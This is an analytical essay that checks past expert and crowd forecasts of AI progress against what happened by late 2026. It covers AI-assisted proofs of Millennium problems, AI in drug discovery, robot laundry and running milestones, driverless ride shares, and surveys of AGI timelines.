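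The second result concerned Yang–Mills theory, which describes the particles that carry the strong nuclear force. On October 26 OpenAI released a computer-checked proof that the quantum version of the theory is mathematically well defined in four dimensions. *I spoke to seven physics experts grappling with the AI revolution* (Kagan-Kans, November 2026) reports that a committee of five outside experts accepted the proof in November. The Millennium problem also requires proof of a "mass gap", meaning that the theory's lightest particle has a mass above zero, and this part was still unproven in late November.

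On November 20 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which Bernhard Riemann proposed in 1859. The hypothesis limits how far the number of primes up to a given size can stray from a standard estimate. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Mathematician Claims He and Claude Found a Riemann Proof* (2026), Alpöge wrote that he found the proof "working with Claude", Anthropic's AI model. He guided the search from a simpler setting towards one where two ideas might work together, and credited Claude with a crucial suggestion late in the argument.

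Alpöge released about 17 million lines of Lean code without a full paper explaining them (MoveTheNeedle.news, *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks*, 2026). The next day, the two organizations that maintain Lean and its main mathematics library endorsed the proof in a statement of "full confidence", quoted in Slashdot's *The New 'Riemann Hypothesis' Proof Has Been Confirmed in Mathlib/Lean Communities* (2026). Lean checks the steps of such a proof, so people need to confirm only that the final statement is the Riemann hypothesis and that the code assumes nothing improper.

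### Which questions the proofs answer

All three results are correct, but they don't all meet the conditions that forecasters were given. Metaculus set the strictest conditions in *When will an AI system, operating independently, solve or determine the undecidability* (2024), which requires the AI to work independently and a peer-reviewed mathematics journal to publish its proof. In June 2026, the median forecast was December 2035, with a 26.5% chance before 2030. Only 17 people had made a forecast, so this is weak evidence of what forecasters in general believed.

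| Question | Navier–Stokes | Yang–Mills, first half | Riemann hypothesis |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 survey: solve a listed problem without further human input | Met | Not a full solution | Not met, because a person guided the search |
| LEAP: solve or substantially assist, with Clay Institute recognition | Late 2028 at the earliest | Only if it helps someone complete the solution | Late 2028 at the earliest, and only after publication of a paper |
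| Metaculus: work independently, with publication in a peer-reviewed journal | Once a journal publishes the proof | Not a full solution | Not met, because a person guided the search |

The Navier–Stokes result closely fits the 2023 survey's wording, since OpenAI gave its model a list of open problems and the model solved one. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026) reports that the agents worked under the direction of OpenAI's mathematicians. The milestone would be less clearly met if that direction included mathematical hints, but starting the agents and deciding how many to run would not count as mathematical help.

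A dispute over credit also affects what "independently" means. Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Alpöge had worked on closely related problems for nearly a year, using AI tools from OpenAI and Anthropic. Buckmaster asked OpenAI whether it had trained its model on their sessions, which contained drafts, and said he got no answer. According to The Pioneer, OpenAI replied that neither its researchers nor its agents saw the pair's work before its release, but that it could not rule out that anonymized data from their use of its products had helped improve its models. The committee on the Yang–Mills proof also complained that OpenAI had not properly credited earlier human work (Douglas, Gross and colleagues, November 2026, *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory*).

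These complaints don't affect whether the proofs are correct. Every AI system learns from human mathematics, and none of the forecasting questions forbids it. But if a central idea came from unpublished drafts, the result would be weaker evidence of how AI would do on a problem that no person was close to solving.

LEAP requires only that AI assisted, but five specialists would have to agree that its contribution was original, important and unlikely without AI. Based on Alpöge's account, Claude's suggestion in the Riemann proof would probably meet this standard. OpenAI has said it won't claim the prize money, but this need not prevent recognition, since the institute also recognized the proof of the Poincaré conjecture by Grigori Perelman, who refused the prize.

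The two-year wait makes LEAP's forecast for 2027 hard to judge. The answer is certain to be "no" under the rules, so the panel's median of 10% was too high and Mayland's 2% was better. As a forecast of what AI could do by the end of 2027, however, 10% was much too low. Many pessimists cited the two-year rule, but anyone who had applied it fully would have answered close to zero.

The same rule could explain part of the low forecast for 2030. Suppose a panelist saw a 50% chance that AI would solve a problem and publish the solution by the end of 2028, and a 40% chance that the institute would then recognize it within two years. Her forecast should be 20%, the same as the median, even though she was fairly optimistic about AI. The rule explains less well why the median expert gave a 40% chance that AI would have no recognized success by 2040, since the institute would usually have had plenty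 of time to recognize a solution by then.

Formal recognition may fall further behind proof in future. Computational Complexity (2026), a blog about theoretical computer science, observes that mathematicians now use Lean to time-stamp their claim to a theorem before writing a readable explanation. Buckmaster held back a result because he had not yet verified it in Lean. A forecasting question that depends on peer review can therefore stay open long after mathematicians agree that the theorem is true. Forecasting organizations could avoid this by asking separate questions about a checked proof and its publication.

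### Theorems fit for top journals

The older task is to prove publishable theorems. The theorems don't have to be published, but AI must choose them itself and prove them routinely. AI's theorems are clearly good enough to publish. Three results of this importance in under three months suggest that success is becoming routine, at least for labs that can pay for it. The survey asked only about the best-resourced labs, so the cost doesn't matter.

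Whether AI chooses its own theorems is less clear. In the three cases above, people had chosen the problems long before. Anthropic gives a better example, from August 2026. Someone asked Claude to work on the Riemann hypothesis, and it did not succeed, but it found an unexpected new result about the zeta function, which the hypothesis is about. Claude offered to write a paper and recommended that a number theorist check the findings. Two of the company's mathematicians examined the work, while Claude and another employee produced a Lean version.

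In that case the AI system found a theorem that nobody had asked for, although a person had chosen the general subject. One example doesn't show that the system can do this routinely. The milestone is probably met, but a strict grader could wait for AI to produce a series of good theorems from questions it posed itself.

### How large the misses were

The table compares the main forecasts with what happened. The chances for 2023 are estimates from the simplest curve that reaches 50% on the stated even-odds date. The real combined curves probably start higher, because a minority of respondents expected quick success. The LEAP figures are interpolated linearly between the panel's medians and are not adjusted for the delay before the Clay Institute can recognize a solution.

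| Milestone | Forecast | Even-odds date | Reached | Years early | Chance given by then |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Match the best in the Putnam | 2016 | 2051 | December 2025 | 25 | About 5% |
| Theorems fit for top journals | 2016 | 2066 | 2026 (?) | 40 | 5–10% |
| Theorems fit for top journals | 2023 | 2045 | 2026 (?) | 19 | About 9% |
| Solve a long-standing problem | 2023 | 2050 | September 2026 | 24 | About 7% |
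| Solve or help solve a Millennium problem | 2025 | About 2038 | September 2026 | 12 | About 4% |

The misses in years are large partly because the forecast dates were distant, since a task forecast for five years ahead can't arrive more than five years early. A fairer comparison is the actual wait as a share of the forecast wait. The Putnam took 27% of the median wait forecast in 2016, and the theorems took about 20%. The long-standing problem took only 11% of the wait forecast in 2023. By this measure, the researchers surveyed in 2023, who had seen GPT-4, did worse than those surveyed in 2016, before large language models existed.

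The probabilities are also evidence against the accuracy of the 2016 researchers' forecasts. Among the respondents who gave probabilities, only three of the 32 tasks had a median ten-year chance of 5% or less: the Putnam, the theorems and the bestselling novel. AI has since done the first two, if the theorems count. If the forecasts were well calibrated and the tasks independent, the chance of this was about one in 300. But the two tasks are closely related, and if a single advance in mathematical reasoning was enough for both, the chance was about one in 20.

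The forecasters disagreed widely in 2025. If the Navier–Stokes proof or the Riemann proof wins recognition by 2030, the quarter of LEAP experts who gave at least 50% will have assigned the outcome at least five times the probability assigned by the quarter who gave 10% or less. The optimists' argument that further improvements to language models, together with tools such as Lean, would be enough now looks right. The argument that AI could only recombine known techniques looks weak. So does the argument from low Tier 4 scores, since those scores rose from about 5% to 97.6% in 14 months.

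The historical rate of solutions was a reasonable starting point, but it described people working without capable AI. It is also a poor guide to the problems that remain. A reader of the blog Computational Complexity objected to an earlier post saying that a solution to P versus NP, the question of whether every puzzle with quickly checkable answers can also be solved quickly, was not expected "anytime soon". The problem was on OpenAI's list in September and the model did not solve it, but one failed attempt lasting days is little evidence either way.

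### Drugs and laboratory biology

Forecasts about experimental science are harder to judge because most of them are not yet due. In the same wave as the Millennium question, LEAP asked what share of sales of recently approved US drugs would come from drugs discovered with AI. The median expert predicted 1.6% in 2027, 5% in 2030 and 25% in 2040. For 2040, the median member of the public predicted 15% and the median superforecaster predicted 45%.

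A quarter of the experts expected drugs discovered with AI to account for most new-drug sales in 2040, while another quarter expected less than 10%. Some optimists pointed out that such drugs had done well in Phase I, the first stage of human trials, which mainly tests safety. Skeptics replied that the drugs' advantage had disappeared in Phase II, where researchers begin to test whether a drug works.

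Timing is the main obstacle to the earlier forecasts coming true. The question counts only drugs found with AI methods that became available after 2022. One panelist noted that the approval process typically takes more than ten years, so a drug discovered in 2023 would usually reach the market after 2033. Reaching 5% by 2030 would require some drugs to get through the process much faster than usual, as COVID-19 vaccines did.

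The outcome could also depend on a single product, because a few drugs account for a large part of all sales. If sales of new drugs totaled $100 billion in a year and one AI-discovered drug made up $25 billion of that, that drug alone would match the experts' median for 2040. AI could also help find dozens of treatments for rare diseases and hardly change the figure. The share of sales is therefore a poor measure of how much AI contributes to discovery. Panelists also disagreed about whether older statistical methods should count as AI.

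As in mathematics, AI reached one milestone in biology earlier than most experts expected. In a 2025 study of biological risks, the Forecasting Research Institute asked experts when AI would match a top team of virologists on a test about troubleshooting laboratory work. Most expected this after 2030. OpenAI's o3 had reached that level by April 2025, before the institute published the forecasts, so most of the forecasts were at least five years too late. However, the test was written, and o3 did not have to make an experiment work.

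### Why experiments are slower

Whether a problem can be settled in writing or needs experiments probably matters more than whether it belongs to mathematics or biology. OpenAI's agents found the Navier–Stokes proof in 88 hours and verified it in 17, but a company with a promising drug still needs years of trials. Suppose discovery takes three years and testing and approval take ten. If AI cuts discovery to three months, a twelfth of the time, the total falls by only about a fifth, from 13 years to ten and a quarter.

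A survey of working scientists supports this explanation. For *AI in Science: Early Insights* (September 2026), a study by Google, Google DeepMind and MIT FutureTech, Codreanu and colleagues questioned 637 scientists in the United States and Britain. Nearly half used AI every day, and on average they thought it saved them almost seven hours a week. But 41% said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown, while about 25% said it had shrunk. The study concludes that as AI makes some stages of research easier, the bottleneck moves to later stages such as testing and checking.

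These are the scientists' own estimates, and people are often poor judges of how much time a tool saves them. Google also sells AI, though it has little reason to invent a growing backlog. The backlog is what one would expect if AI speeds up thinking and writing more than laboratory work, but it could have grown for other reasons, such as a shortage of money or staff. The survey doesn't measure discoveries, so it can't show how much faster any field is moving.

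LEAP's forecast of AI use in research has a different weakness, which is that the measure used to judge it may undercount that use. The median expert predicted that the share of papers engaging with AI in physics, materials science and medicine would rise from about 3% in 2022 to about 30% in 2030, while the public predicted about 21%. The organizers will judge these predictions using a repeat of an earlier study, and many panelists expected its method to miss some use of AI. One wrote that researchers may come to see AI as they see computers and stop mentioning it in their abstracts. The measured share could then fall short of 30% even if almost every scientist used AI daily.

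The drug forecasts can first be checked at the end of 2027. The experts' median forecast for that year is only 1.6% of new-drug sales, so one approved drug that sells well could push the share above it. Without one, the share will probably be zero, which would be little evidence for or against the forecast of 25% for 2040.

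## Forecasts for robots and driverless vehicles

In 2016, AI researchers expected a robot to fold laundry within five and a half years and a machine to match the best contestants in the Putnam mathematics competition in 35 years. A machine reached that level in the Putnam in 2025, but robots still fold most clothes more slowly than a shop assistant.

Every AI Impacts survey since 2016 has included three robot tasks, and the 2023 survey added a fourth, wiring a new house. Respondents to the surveys also forecast when machines could do the whole job of a truck driver or a surgeon.

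| Milestone | Main conditions | Even odds, 2016 survey | Even odds, 2022 and 2023 surveys | December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fold laundry | As well and as fast as a typical clothing-shop employee | Late 2021 | Later each time, but by 2033 | Not shown (?) |
| Assemble LEGO | Any set, from its instructions, with non-specialized hardware | 2026 | Later each time, but by 2033 | Not shown |
| 5 km race | Beat the fastest people through city streets, on two legs | 2026 | Later in 2022, earlier again in 2023, by 2033 | Unsettled (?) |
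| Wire a house | Physically install the wiring in a new home | Not asked | 2035–2050 | Not shown |
| Truck driver | The whole job, better and more cheaply than people | 2027 | After 2027, by the mid-2030s | Not met |
| Surgeon | The whole job, better and more cheaply than people | 2053 | After 2053 | Not met |

The 2016 dates for tasks are medians from the respondents who gave years, and the 2016 dates for the two jobs are combined forecasts. Most of the newer dates are limits taken from the graph in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, which ranks the tasks by how far their dates moved between 2022 and 2023.

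### Demonstrations, races and paid work

The laundry forecast has failed by the widest margin. Its median date passed five years ago, and the date by which respondents gave it a 90% chance passed in summer 2026. Epoch AI's *Where Autonomy Works* (2026), a review of what robots could do in February, describes much progress on easy items. The company Physical Intelligence reports that its robots succeed with 95% of T-shirts and shorts but only 75% of harder items such as jeans. They take about five times as long as a person to fold a towel, at least ten times as long for jeans, and about twenty times as long for an inside-out T-shirt.

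Another company, DYNA Robotics, does paid work. Its robot folded over 200,000 towels for ten commercial clients in three months, and 99% passed inspection. In a separate test, it folded more than 850 napkins in 24 hours without help, which Epoch AI puts at roughly 60% of human speed. The robot took about 100 seconds per napkin, so that figure implies a person would take a full minute, which seems slow. A newer version folds about 40 shirts an hour, or one every 90 seconds, while shop assistants usually take well under a minute.

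Epoch AI classes basic laundry as "validated in lab", but it allowed the robot to be ten times slower than a person, while the survey required it to be as fast as a shop worker. However, the survey asked only what a leading lab could build within a year. A lab that concentrated on T-shirts might manage that, though a mixed pile of clothes would be much harder.

No robot has come close to assembling any LEGO set from its instructions. In September 2025, the company Generalist AI showed a robot copying structures of a few bricks that a person had just built. In furniture assembly, a related problem, the best demonstration in Epoch AI's review is a robot from Berkeley that holds one type of plank in place while a person drives the screws.

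Long assembly tasks are difficult because small errors accumulate. A robot that places each brick correctly 99% of the time would finish a 300-piece set without a mistake about one time in twenty. At 99.9%, it would succeed about three times in four. A robot can correct its mistakes, but it has to detect them first, and by then many other bricks may cover the misplaced one.

The race milestone is much more likely to have been met. In April 2025 the fastest humanoid in a Beijing half-marathon took 2 hours 40 minutes. A year later a humanoid built by the phone maker Honor won the same event in 50 minutes 26 seconds, several minutes faster than the human world record. At that average pace it would cover 5 km in just under 12 minutes, compared with about 12 minutes 50 seconds for the fastest human road runners. The robots ran in a lane separated from the human runners, and a strict grader might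 require a win in an ordinary street race. But the survey's task description didn't include other runners or traffic, so the task was more likely than not feasible by its median date.

Robots are forecast to be at least nine years away from wiring a house, and so far they have demonstrated only parts of the work. In one experiment described by Epoch AI, a robot inserted four types of rigid connector successfully every time, taking 27 seconds each. The battery maker CATL claims that humanoid robots can plug flexible cables into battery packs at human speed with 99% reliability. Electricians also work with flexible cable, but they have to pull it through walls that differ in every house.

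Driverless trucks are already in commercial use. Caterpillar and Komatsu have deployed thousands of autonomous hauling trucks in remote mines, where the mine operator controls the whole site. On public roads, Aurora began driverless deliveries between Dallas and Houston in the spring of 2025, but put a person back in the driver's seat within weeks at the truck manufacturer's request. To meet the survey's standard, driverless trucks would have to do a truck driver's whole job, on any route, at lower cost than a human. Driving a few highway routes in good conditions falls well short of that, and the 2016 forecast of 2027 now looks too early.

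Counts of robotic operations are a poor measure of surgical automation. Intuitive Surgical's machines were used in more than 3.2 million procedures in 2025, and England's health service wants robots to support 500,000 operations a year by 2035, up from 70,000 in 2023/24, according to the technology newsletter One Giant Leap's *Why we might be searching for aliens the wrong way*. A surgeon controls the instruments throughout these operations, so the totals could rise tenfold without automating any of the surgeon's job. Better evidence comes from an experiment from July 2025, in which a Johns Hopkins University robot carried out the clipping and cutting stage of gallbladder removal on eight pig organs without a person controlling it. The organs were not in living animals, where bleeding and movement make the work harder.

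### Forecasts of driverless rides

In LEAP's first wave, in the summer of 2025, panelists forecast what percentage of US ride-hailing trips autonomous vehicles would provide in 2027 and 2030. The vehicles had to meet Level 4 on the scale of the engineering body SAE, meaning they drive themselves within set areas or conditions and need nobody ready to take over. Panelists saw an estimate that such vehicles provided 0.27% of trips in the last quarter of 2024. The median expert predicted 7.3% for 2027 and 20% for 2030.

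In an interview with the Forecasting Research Institute, the superforecaster Dan Mayland forecast a share of 2.2% at the end of 2027 and 17.3% at the end of 2030. Both figures come from doubling the starting share of 0.27% every year. The experts' medians imply that the share would triple each year until 2027 and then grow by only 40% a year. New products often spread quickly at first and then more slowly, but they usually slow down when most customers already have them, and 7% is far from that.

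Mayland thought the other forecasters had tied the spread of driverless cars too closely to progress in AI. He compared AI's abilities to a battery that charges quickly and discharges slowly, because companies must expand city by city and deal with new regulations in each one. He thought growth could be faster than he forecast if regulators were permissive and Tesla turned cars already on the road into driverless taxis, or slower if an accident led to a regulatory backlash. A single year without growth would halve his 2030 forecast to under 9%.

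He spent part of his time on the wording. SAE might change its definition of Level 4, and the starting figure covered only Waymo, the driverless taxi company owned by Google's parent. Waymo publishes good data, but Tesla, Uber and Lyft might not, which would make the true share hard to establish.

Waymo was giving about 150,000 paid rides a week in late 2024. If that was 0.27% of the market, Americans were taking about 55 million ride-hailing trips a week. Assuming the market stays the same size, we can use that total to convert the forecasts into weekly rides.

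| | Share of trips | Driverless rides a week |
|---|---|---|
| Late 2024 | 0.27% | 150,000 |
| Waymo, November 2026 | About 0.9% | Over 500,000 |
| Mayland, 2027 | 2.2% | 1.2 million |
| Median expert, 2027 | 7.3% | 4.1 million |
| Mayland, 2030 | 17.3% | 9.6 million |
| Median expert, 2030 | 20% | 11 million |

The November figure comes from Fortune's *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (November 2026). Annual doubling would have produced about 600,000 rides a week by the end of 2026, and annual tripling about 1.35 million. Waymo has therefore grown slightly more slowly than Mayland assumed and much more slowly than the experts' forecast requires. Other companies provide some rides, but they would need to provide more than Waymo does for the experts' forecast to be on track. The industry would have to grow roughly eightfold almost immediately to average 7.3% over 2027.

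Mayland's warning about a backlash has partly come true. According to Fortune, California barred Waymo from freeways on November 11, 2026, after several of its cars entered a construction closure and one tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. Waymo then paused driverless freeway rides nationwide. City rides continued, so the pause mostly affects longer trips, such as those to airports. It need not mean a year without growth, but it was Waymo's second freeway pause that year, which suggests that freeway service will spread slowly.

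Waymo's own analysis of more than 270 million driverless miles found 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers would have had. This is compatible with the events in California, because a car can be much safer than a person on average and still respond badly to a rare situation that most people would understand immediately.

### Feasible and in use

By the definition used in the researcher surveys, driverless taxis have been feasible since at least October 2020, when Waymo opened a service without safety drivers to the public in part of Phoenix. Four years later, driverless cars provided about one in 370 ride-hailing trips. A 2016 forecast that driverless taxis would be feasible by 2020 would therefore have been right, but a forecast that they would be common by 2024 would have been badly wrong.

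One working system can show that a technology is feasible, but widespread use also depends on factories, maintenance and customers. If each car gives 25 rides a day, 11 million rides a week requires about 63,000 cars. In *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?*, Denain and Rivière (2026) contrast physical production with software, which a company can copy as soon as it works. The roboticist Rodney Brooks considers getting a system to work at scale "orders of magnitude harder" than satisfying the first few dozen customers. He describes a Waymo ride that left him somewhere other than his house, even after he spent more than 20 minutes on the line with customer support. Staff can sort out such problems by hand in a small service, but with millions of rides a week, even a 1% failure rate would mean tens of thousands of calls.

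The two kinds of forecast can also be wrong for different reasons. The laundry forecast was about ability, regardless of price, so its failure suggests that researchers misjudged the technology. The experts' forecast for 2027 can be wrong even if every Waymo drives perfectly. The surveys' questions about truck drivers and surgeons fall between the two, because they are about feasibility but require the machine to be cheaper than a person.

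### Why physical tasks took longer

Lack of training data is the explanation with the most support. Language models learned from text that people had already written, but there is no comparable record of what hands feel and do. Stanford Emerging Technology Review's *Robotics* (2026) says the speed of future advances will depend partly on the supply of high-quality training data. The most direct evidence concerns transfer, which is how well a robot copes with objects and places it has not been trained on. Epoch AI considers transfer the main bottleneck. Physical Intelligence trained one model on data from about 104 homes, and in unfamiliar homes that model performed almost as well as one trained in them. For most of the tasks in a set of household challenges, the company's robots had much less data, under nine hours per task, and they succeeded about 52% of the time.

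More data is only part of the answer, because some physical tasks also tolerate errors better than others. Epoch AI notes that a robot can safely be 10 cm off course when crossing a room, but not when reaching for a glass. Navigation is also easier to practice in simulation, since it involves no contact forces. This fits the results well, as the running milestone came closest to being met and the most successful commercial robots drive, fly or move boxes.

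Hardware is a weaker explanation for the missed survey dates. The Stanford Emerging Technology Review lists cost, complexity, energy use and safety among the obstacles for humanoids, and these do make them harder to sell. But the surveys asked what the richest labs could build, so the $130,000 price of one of Figure's humanoids is irrelevant. Speed of movement isn't the problem either, since a humanoid can now outrun a champion.

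The supply of robots has also grown much faster than their real-world use. Manufacturers made more than 20,000 humanoids in 2025, ten times as many as in 2024, while real-world use rose by just 10%, according to *Humanoid robot production surges tenfold in 2025 but commercial deployments remain limited*, by the market research firm Interact Analysis. If a shortage of machines had been the main constraint, use should have risen far more. Most of the new robots went to research and similar purposes, including data collection, which again suggests that companies see data as the bottleneck. Reliability also matters, but it depends on software as well as motors. Robots that pick items in warehouses work more than 99% of the time because their owners can design the building around them.

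Regulation can't explain the results for laundry or LEGO, because neither task requires a permit. It does limit driverless taxis, trucks and surgery, but its effect is hard to separate from the limits of what the technology can do, because California acted after the cars had made mistakes. Rules probably account for some of the gap between the experts' forecast of 7.3% and the likely share in 2027, but building and servicing enough cars would be difficult even without them.

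The last explanation is that the survey required human performance throughout. This is somewhat plausible for laundry, since a robot that took ten times as long would still be useful to someone who was out. It is less plausible for LEGO, because robots haven't assembled even one ordinary set from its instructions. Strict wording also doesn't explain why physical tasks lagged behind others. The standard for the mathematics tasks was far higher than the level of a typical shop employee, and AI met it decades earlier than forecast.

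Lack of effort may explain why AI still hasn't mastered Angry Birds, but it can't explain why robots haven't mastered laundry. Several well-funded companies have worked on laundry for years, and consumers in surveys rank it among the two jobs they most want a robot to do.

### Whether forecasters saw it coming

In 2016, laundry had the eighth-earliest median of the 32 tasks, ahead of translation, transcription and the history essay. Respondents who gave probabilities thought robots were much more likely to manage the LEGO and laundry tasks than the race, but the race is the one that robots have probably managed. Moravec's paradox had been well known since the 1980s, but it had little visible effect on the answers.

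By 2023 the researchers had begun to distinguish between physical tasks and language tasks. They moved their dates for laundry and LEGO later and many of their dates for language tasks earlier. They still gave laundry and LEGO each at least an even chance by 2033, and they expected the mathematics that AI went on to do in 2026 to come well after that.

LEAP's "slow" and "moderate" scenarios for 2030 reflect the gap between software and robotics by pairing demanding software work with loading a dishwasher. Figure's robot can already load a dishwasher, add detergent and start it at a little over half of human speed, but it has handled only larger items and has not shown that it can work in unfamiliar kitchens. This is close to the "slow" scenario. The "moderate" scenario covers any US home, so meeting it depends as much on working in unfamiliar kitchens as on speed.

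In 2026 the panel answered a separate wave of questions about robotics. The Forecasting Research Institute's spring 2026 question about artificial general intelligence excluded physical work, so the panel's median date of 2050 could prove correct even if robots still cannot wire a house by then.

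## Forecasts of when AI will match people at everything

The most quoted AI forecasts give a date by which machines will do everything, or nearly everything, that people can do. In the main expert surveys since 2012, the year with a 50% chance of this has fallen between 2040 and 2061. Several people who run AI companies or follow them closely now expect something similar before 2030. Some definitions leave out physical work, at which robots are still slow, but that explains only part of the disagreement.

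### The half-chance dates in order

In 2012 and 2013, the philosophers Müller and Bostrom sent a short questionnaire to about 550 people and received 170 responses. They defined high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) as a machine that can do most human professions at least as well as a typical person (*Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, 2016). The median respondent gave HLMI a 10% chance of existing by 2022, 50% by 2040 and 90% by 2075.

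The 2040 date depends heavily on who replied. Attendees of two conferences on artificial general intelligence (AGI) supplied 72 of the responses, and their median was 2040. The median was 2048 among attendees of a conference on the philosophy of AI, and 2050 among both members of a Greek AI association and a group of the world's most cited AI authors. Without the AGI attendees' responses, the overall median would have been between 2048 and 2050.

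AI Impacts kept the name high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) for its surveys of researchers but made the milestone much harder, requiring AI to be able to do every task instead of most professions. The year by which the combined forecast gave a 50% chance of HLMI barely changed between the 2016 and 2022 surveys, then moved 13 years earlier in the 2023 survey.

The best-known Metaculus question on AGI is narrower. To count as AGI, a single system must pass a two-hour conversation test against determined judges, assemble a detailed model car, answer exam questions in many subjects and write correct programs. The forecast date fell from 2039 in 2023 to 2031 in 2025.

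| Forecast | What AI must do | 50% date | Other dates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Müller and Bostrom, 2012–13 | Most professions, as well as a typical person | 2040 | 10% by 2022, 90% by 2075 |
| Researchers, 2016 | Every task, better and more cheaply than workers | 2061 | 10% by 2025 |
| Researchers, 2019 | Almost every task people can do now | 2060 | – |
| Researchers, 2022 | Same as 2016 | 2060 | 10% by 2029 |
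| Researchers, 2023 | Same as 2016 | 2047 | 10% by 2027, 80% by 2110 |
| Metaculus, 2023 | Four demanding tests | 2039 | – |
| Metaculus, 2025 | Same four tests | 2031 | – |
| LEAP experts, spring 2026 | Nearly all non-physical work, better than most professionals | 2050, if it happens before 2100 | 25% by 2039, 75% by 2065, on the same condition |

Forecasts differ as much within each group as between the surveys. In 2016, researchers who had been undergraduates in Asia expected HLMI in 30 years (2046), while those who had been undergraduates in North America expected it in 74 (2090). *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* reports that the Asian group gave significantly earlier dates in all three surveys. Both groups publish at the same conferences and can read the same papers, so differences in technical knowledge probably don't explain the 44-year gap.

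The later dates in the table may also be too early to represent what respondents thought. Müller and Bostrom let respondents answer "never", and 28 did so when asked for the year by which the chance would reach 90%. The published medians exclude those answers, and including them would have moved the 90% date beyond 2075.

### Every task by 2047, every job by 2116

The 2023 survey also included a question about the full automation of labor (FAOL), the point at which machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply than people. The combined forecast was a 10% chance of FAOL by 2037 and a 50% chance by 2116, 69 years after the 50% date for HLMI. The gap was also more than 60 years in the 2016 and 2022 surveys.

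These answers contradict each other. An occupation consists of tasks, so if machines can do every task, they can do every occupation. The chance of FAOL by any given year should therefore be at least as high as the chance of HLMI. But the HLMI forecast reaches 50% in 2047, while a simple curve through the two FAOL dates gives only about a 16% chance of FAOL by then.

Grace and her coauthors say they don't know the reason for the gap, but they mention two differences between the questions. One is that only the HLMI question told respondents to assume that science would continue without major disruption. For this to explain a drop from 50% to 16%, the other respondents would have had to see about a two-in-three chance that a disaster would prevent automation by 2047, and hardly anyone can have believed that.

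The other difference, which is a more promising explanation, is that respondents to the FAOL question had first forecast the automation of four particular jobs and then named a job likely to be among the last automated. Someone who has just pictured a difficult job will probably give a later date than someone thinking about "tasks" in general. This can't be the whole explanation, because respondents gave dates after 2050 for surgeons and AI researchers before they had to think of the last job, and each of those jobs is only a small part of "every task".

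The word "occupation" therefore seems to produce later dates. The word "task" suggests something short with a clear result, while a job also involves responsibility, customers and unexpected problems. Respondents may also have thought about when employers would replace people, although they were told in both questions to consider only what was feasible.

A third calculation from the same survey supports the earlier date. Researchers estimated how far their own area had advanced towards human level since they joined it. If someone has worked in an area for eight years and thinks it has covered 40% of the distance, the remaining 60% should take another 12 years at the same speed. The median projection was 19 years, or about 2042. Any acceleration would make the date earlier. But the date is for a typical area, and HLMI requires the slowest areas to reach human level too.

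A small change in the question moved the answer by 69 years, from 2047 to 2116, so most respondents probably had no particular date in mind and worked one out on the spot. Merging the two questions, as Adamczewski did, doesn't resolve the contradiction. In the AI Impacts guide to the method, Grace recommends treating the forecasts as rough estimates.

### What the LEAP panel's 2050 means

The newest figures from a large expert panel come from LEAP's survey of April and May 2026. The Forecasting Research Institute defined AGI as a commercially available system that beats 90% of professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the non-physical tasks in each. The definition allows the system to cost up to five times as much as a person. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system existed. The median forecast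 for when this would happen, assuming it did, was 2050.

Multiplying the conditional figures by 80% gives the overall chances:

| By | Chance, if AGI comes before 2100 | Overall chance |
|---|---|---|
| 2039 | 25% | 20% |
| 2050 | 50% | 40% |
| 2065 | 75% | 60% |
| 2100 | 100% | 80% |

The overall chance reaches 50% when the conditional chance is 62.5%, since 0.8 × 0.625 = 0.5. Because 62.5% is halfway between the figures for 2050 and 2065, the overall chance reaches 50% in about 2057. Superforecasters also gave a median chance of 80%, and their conditional date was 2047, so their overall chance by that year was 40%.

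This calculation treats the median probability and the median date as one person's answers. They may come from different experts, and those who doubt that AGI will come at all probably also give later dates. The late 2050s is therefore an approximation, but it is a much better summary than "experts expect AGI by 2050".

LEAP's milestone is easier than HLMI in several ways, because it excludes physical work, allows AI to fail at a tenth of the tasks and permits a higher cost. Yet LEAP's overall date is about ten years later than the 2047 that researchers gave in 2023. Part of the reason may be that the system must be on sale and a majority of the panel must accept it. It seems plausible that these requirements add two or three years, but not ten. The later date doesn't show that AI researchers have become more cautious, because LEAP's panel also includes economists and policy researchers,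 and it answered a different question.

### Forecasts of 2030 or sooner

The people who give the earliest dates for AGI mostly define it in terms of mental work. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind defines it as a system with the full range of human cognitive abilities. In October 2026, *'It's Soon'* in The Free Press Journal reported that he expected it within two to three years. His cofounder Shane Legg uses "Minimal AGI" for a system that can do the kinds of thinking people can typically do. In November, Legg gave a 65% chance of Minimal AGI before 2028, according to Digg's *Shane Legg gives 'Minimal AGI' before 2028 a 65% shot*.

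The AI Futures Project, the group behind the *AI 2027* scenario, forecasts a sequence of milestones. The first is the Automated Coder, which its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) defines as the point when an AGI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. In that update, Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who leads the project, moved his median for this milestone from late 2029 to mid-2028. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead brought their dates forward only slightly in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026).

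The group made a much larger change in November. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, all the authors wrote that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers would probably arrive in 2027, unless companies or governments deliberately slowed development. They gave a 35–65% chance that AI would beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

Volunteers gave early dates well before the successes of 2026. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* reports that half of the respondents to the survey behind AI Digest's *AI 2025 Forecasts* (2025) expected HLMI by 2030, and 90% expected it by 2040. They used the definition from the researcher surveys, which apparently included robotics, so they expected the same event about 17 years sooner than the researchers had.

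The main argument for early dates is that AI will speed up AI research. Suppose that going from an automated coder to a system that can do all mental work would take ten years at the present pace. It would take five years if AI made research twice as fast, and one year if AI made it ten times as fast. Someone who expects automated coding in 2028 could therefore expect the second system in 2029 or 2033, or in 2038 with no speed-up. The AI Futures Project changed its forecast in November mainly because it estimated that AI was already accelerating research at one company.

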